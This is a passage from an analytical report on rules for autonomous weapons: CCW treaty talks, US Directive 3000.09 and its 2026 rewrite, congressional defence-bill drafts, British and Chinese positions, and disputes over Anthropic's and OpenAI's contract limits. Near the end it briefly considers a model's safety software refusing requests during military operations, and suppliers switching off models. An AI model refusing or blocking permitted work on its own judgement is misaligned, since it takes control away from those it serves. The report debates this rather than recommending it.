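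European states wanted to build on the text but disagreed about how far to go. Austria called for treaty negotiations and said another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Switzerland also wanted a binding agreement but would accept one that combined binding and non-binding parts. France was willing to negotiate an instrument but would also accept a weaker mandate that could win consensus. The United Kingdom and Germany supported further work without insisting on a treaty.

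Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa were among the states that wanted negotiations to begin. Brazil said that simply continuing the existing discussions was unacceptable. Panama proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat them. The ICRC had urged states to start negotiating a treaty in 2027. During the conference, it warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve "meaningful human control", so that older term is still in use outside the negotiated text.

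Human Rights Watch reported in September that 76 states supported negotiations, including a majority of the CCW's members (70). Midway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots published a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figures measure different things, since a state can favour a binding agreement in principle without voting to start negotiations now. Neither majority was enough, because the CCW decides by consensus.

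The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and by 166 to 3 in December 2024. Its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and refers to the expert group's work "with a view to future negotiations". These resolutions do not bind states to negotiate, and states that vote for them do not necessarily support a treaty.

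Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. South Africa wants a treaty on autonomous weapons but opposes moving the talks because this could divide states further. Singapore argues that a treaty would hardly be effective without the countries that develop and use the weapons. Staying in the CCW keeps those countries in the talks, but it also lets any one of them block a rule that would give a supervisor who has doubts the power to stop an attack.

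## National rules and company contracts

Without waiting for agreement in Geneva, a government can give its operators the power to stop an attack. The Pentagon took a step towards this in 2012 with Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which it revised in 2023. In 2026 the White House ordered another revision, Congress drafted rules of its own, and the Pentagon had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits that the company wanted to keep in its contract. Each of these rules helps an operator who doubts a target only if it gives them the power to stop the attack and the time and information to decide.

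### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's main purpose is to reduce the risk that a weapon will fail and attack something its users did not intend, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. Its central requirement is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The 2012 version used the same phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, wrote that changing it would have been very significant because it had long been central to the American position at the United Nations.

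Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels" of human judgement. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. The American argument is reasonable, since a ship's gun and a strike on a parked truck need different rules, but the directive leaves the people who build and field each weapon to decide which rule applies.

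The directive does not require a human in the loop. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that it does not demand manual control. A person could assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon, which could then operate by itself. However, a Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be true of what US forces do, but the directive's text has a whole category for autonomous weapons.

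Another of its categories, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, comes closest to protecting a doubtful operator. By definition, its operators must be able to step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". But this requirement concerns total damage, so a weapon could meet it and still hit one wrong target before anyone could react.

The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand, that shows them the state of the system and that gives them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and training must teach operators and commanders what its autonomy can and cannot do. An operator with this training is more likely to recognise an untested camera angle. But a screen could show that the sensor, the data link and the classifier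 are all working without showing any evidence about the target, such as the tubes on the truck.

The truck case probably falls outside the directive. The Department of Defense excludes systems that are not weapons, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand. If Maven labels the truck and an officer orders an artillery strike with unguided shells, neither the software nor the shells are covered. The law of war still applies, but the directive's requirements for interfaces and testing do not.

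### Senior review and waivers

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, once before formal development begins and again before the weapon goes into use. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire only at objects, not people.

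Senior officials have more time than an operator, and they can refuse a weapon that operators would have no way to stop. But they cannot judge a particular target, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive all but the legal part of the review when there is an urgent military need.

Congress has responded with a law for the 2026 fiscal year that requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. The notice must be unclassified, although it may have a classified annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law does not require another notice if the waiver runs longer than planned. They suggest requiring one so that a temporary exception cannot continue for years without Congress noticing.

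### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year afterwards. The stated aim was to keep up with AI's changing abilities while adopting systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

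The deadline passed on 3 September. There was no sign of a published replacement by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. An earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so members of Congress might learn of a revision before the public does.

The memorandum's instructions could lead to a stricter directive or a looser one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for AI systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", but also for faster adoption. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the signing to warn that a hurried update could weaken testing or human judgement. He also argued, as critics of autonomous weapons seldom do, that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded American weapon into killing an ally's civilians because the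 ally might then close its bases to US forces. In that case, an operator who noticed the decoy would protect access to the bases as well as the civilians.

Gallego asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff working on civilian harm. NOTUS reported that he had not yet received a reply. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and co-wrote the aircraft studies described above, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, but that it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

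Reliability is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. A commander wants a weapon that hits launchers, and might accept a fairly high rate of mistakes to get it. The military wants to avoid hitting farm trucks, but it also wants speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

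### The 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill almost every year, and in 2026 both chambers used it to propose rules on autonomous weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but says much more about what a weapon must have:

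- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end the attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The draft would also create a repository of incidents, including near misses. Inquiries rarely record attacks that supervisors stopped in time. If the repository included them, the Pentagon could work out how often operators' doubts are right.

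Other parts of the draft support the same aim less directly. One would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Another, from the Democrat Mark Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study whether AI makes soldiers lose essential skills, since an operator who no longer practises recognising vehicles will have fewer well-founded doubts about what a machine identifies. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that weapons work against realistic opponents, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

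The Senate draft also has weak points. NOTUS points out that it does not say what human judgement would look like. Basumallik and colleagues add that it does not mention the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the rules could still be waived for an urgent need.

The House version is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to rewrite its policy and let it decide most of the specifics. But it calls for procedures to identify who is responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. Naming the person who can terminate an attack matters in a case like the Patriot shootdown of the US Navy jet, where an officer did not realise what his order would do.

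The House draft also goes further than the current directive by covering AI that recommends targets, plans operations or helps to choose weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would bring Maven under the Pentagon's autonomy policy, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, told the magazine would be a "big change". Planning a strike used to involve many specialists who could check one another, and Clark says it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system has weighed the same considerations. The truck's supervisor would gain more from this extension than from a stricter definition of an autonomous weapon.

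The House passed its version of the US defence bill on 22 July. Negotiators then combined it with the Senate committee's draft, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December. The compromise authorises about $1.14 trillion and leaves out limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). Both chambers must pass it and the president must sign it before it becomes law.

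The committee drafts do not reliably show what the final law will require. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the section headings on procurement and research mention standards for autonomous defences against small drones and requirements for uncrewed boats. None of those headings matches the Senate's rules on human judgement, the means of termination or the incident repository. If the negotiators kept those rules, they put them in a later part of the bill.

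Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building the organisation that would use the weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes preparations for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. If the command writes its procedures before Congress or the Pentagon settles the rules, those procedures may become the rules in practice.

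### British and Chinese positions

Britain's main official statement is *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which its Ministry of Defence published in 2022. It opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and says that people must remain responsible however autonomous a system is. Like the American directive, it does not require someone to watch every attack. People can exercise control in real time or by setting the limits within which a weapon operates. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences against hypersonic missiles may need to fire faster than a person can react.

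The statement also requires users of an AI system to understand it and its outputs well enough for their role, and designers to build in ways to make this possible. This is closer to what the truck's supervisor needs than the American demand for information about the state of the system, because the supervisor would have to understand an output such as "launcher, 94%". In 2024 the ministry followed the statement with JSP 936, a rulebook on dependable AI. It applies to AI across British defence, so it covers advisory software as well as weapons, as the US House draft would.

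In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it describes by five features: they are lethal, no person controls them at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed what people expect. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but must remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

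As written, that last condition gives an operator who has doubts more power than the American directive does. But if a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing, since few armies want a weapon that they cannot stop and that kills indiscriminately. The paper is also a diplomatic position and does not show what orders Chinese operators receive.

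| Rule | Power to stop | Time to decide | Information about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only if the weapon has a supervisor | No minimum | System status and training |
| US Senate committee draft | Yes, with manual control as a fail-safe | No minimum | Monitoring data, and records of how the system chose the target |
| US House version | Names who may terminate | No minimum | Left to the Pentagon |
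| British policy | Depends on the weapon | No minimum | Users must understand the system's outputs |
| Chinese position | People can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time | No minimum | None specified |

None of the national rules in the table guarantees the operator time to review a target, so an army could satisfy any of them with a stop button that an overloaded operator never has time to press. A rule could require each commander to set, record and justify a minimum review time for each kind of target, since a single figure for every weapon would make little sense. An inquiry could then ask why a commander had allowed 72 seconds for a parked truck.

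### Anthropic's refusal

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, Liang reports. Anthropic already had a Pentagon contract, and US forces were using Claude on classified networks. The company refused to remove two bans from its terms, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on use in fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the second limit in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that partly autonomous weapons were useful and that fully autonomous ones might one day be necessary for national defence, but he objected that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved. He said the company had offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability, but the offer had not been accepted.

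Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, and that this was irrelevant. In their view, the law and the chain of command govern how the military fights, and a supplier should have no say. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might use for spying or sabotage.

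Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the president's order and the designation, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude under Lin's ruling. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. As of April, neither court had made a final decision on how far the government may go in punishing a supplier for its terms.

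The June memorandum adopted the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to write contracts so that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system, according to LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* adds that, as far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

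Anthropic's limit would not have helped the truck's supervisor. It ruled out weapons that attack with no person involved, but a person approves Maven's targets, and Anthropic did not object to that use. An army could obey the limit and still give the supervisor a label, a score and 72 seconds. The limit does keep a person in a position to doubt, which every other protection depends on, but it does not ensure that the person's doubt affects the decision.

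### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It also named autonomous weapons as one of its limits, but worded the limit differently from Anthropic. Its published contract language allows all lawful uses and says that the Pentagon will not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

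What OpenAI's contract requires depends on the laws and policies it refers to. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, but allows a commander to exercise it before the weapon selects a target. A weapon could therefore comply with both the directive and the contract even if nobody is watching it. OpenAI said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so loosening the directive later would not change the contract. This protects the company against the June rewrite, but the earlier version of the directive did not require a human in the loop.

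OpenAI also relied on technical arrangements. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and that its security-cleared staff would remain involved. It argued that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on board. That is a good argument about a drone whose radio link is being jammed, but it is weak when a distant model chooses the targets and sends them to the weapons.

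The safety software could also conflict with the June memorandum. If it refused a request during an operation, the Pentagon might say that a company had prevented use of the system. The operator would probably gain little either way. A model's refusal may prevent some attacks, but it is another machine decision, and it may come when the operator has no doubt.

### Whether suppliers should set limits

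One argument for letting suppliers set limits is that Anthropic and OpenAI have seen their models fail in ways that a general has not. Manufacturers of other equipment routinely state the conditions in which it is safe, and few people think an engine maker interferes in strategy by publishing a maximum temperature. Another argument is that the government can easily change its own limits. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09, can waive the review it requires, and was ordered to rewrite it in 90 days. A supplier must agree to any change in its contract, so contractual limits can hold while Congress decides.

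Those who object to suppliers setting moral conditions have a strong argument about authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can vote out a company's chief executive. If every supplier added its own conditions, a commander might find that one program would help defend a base and another would not. A supplier that could switch off its model during a battle would have a power nobody had given it, and soldiers could die as a result. The supplier may also know little about what it is forbidding, because it cannot see the classified operation.

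Just Security notes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that confusion over the definition extended to the Anthropic dispute. Read literally, a ban on fully autonomous weapons might cover the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles, a situation where waiting for a person to decide is most dangerous.

A limit set by one company cannot replace a law, because it lasts only until the buyer finds another supplier. OpenAI's agreement gave the Pentagon another supplier almost at once. A refusal can still be worth making, since it makes the issue public and may slow things down. In June, senators from both parties backed rules on autonomous weapons, and Liang connects their interest to growing unease about the administration's changes to AI policy.

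The objection about authority is much weaker when a supplier says that its model does not work in certain conditions than when it says that a use is wrong. Amodei's stated reason was about reliability, but the limit was a flat ban, with no test that a better model could pass. A contract term based on reliability could include such a test. It might allow a model to classify vehicles only from the sensors and angles that its makers had tested, and require a new test after every update. The memorandum's rule against suppliers modifying a system could even support such a term, because an unannounced update might change the error rates on which an operator relies.

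Such a term would leave the decision about each attack with the armed forces. The supplier would have to disclose how often its model had been wrong and in what conditions, and the army would have to show those figures on the supervisor's screen. In the case of the truck, the supervisor would learn that nobody had tested the software on flatbeds carrying pipes. This would give the supervisor a better reason to ask for another picture than anything in the 2026 contracts does.
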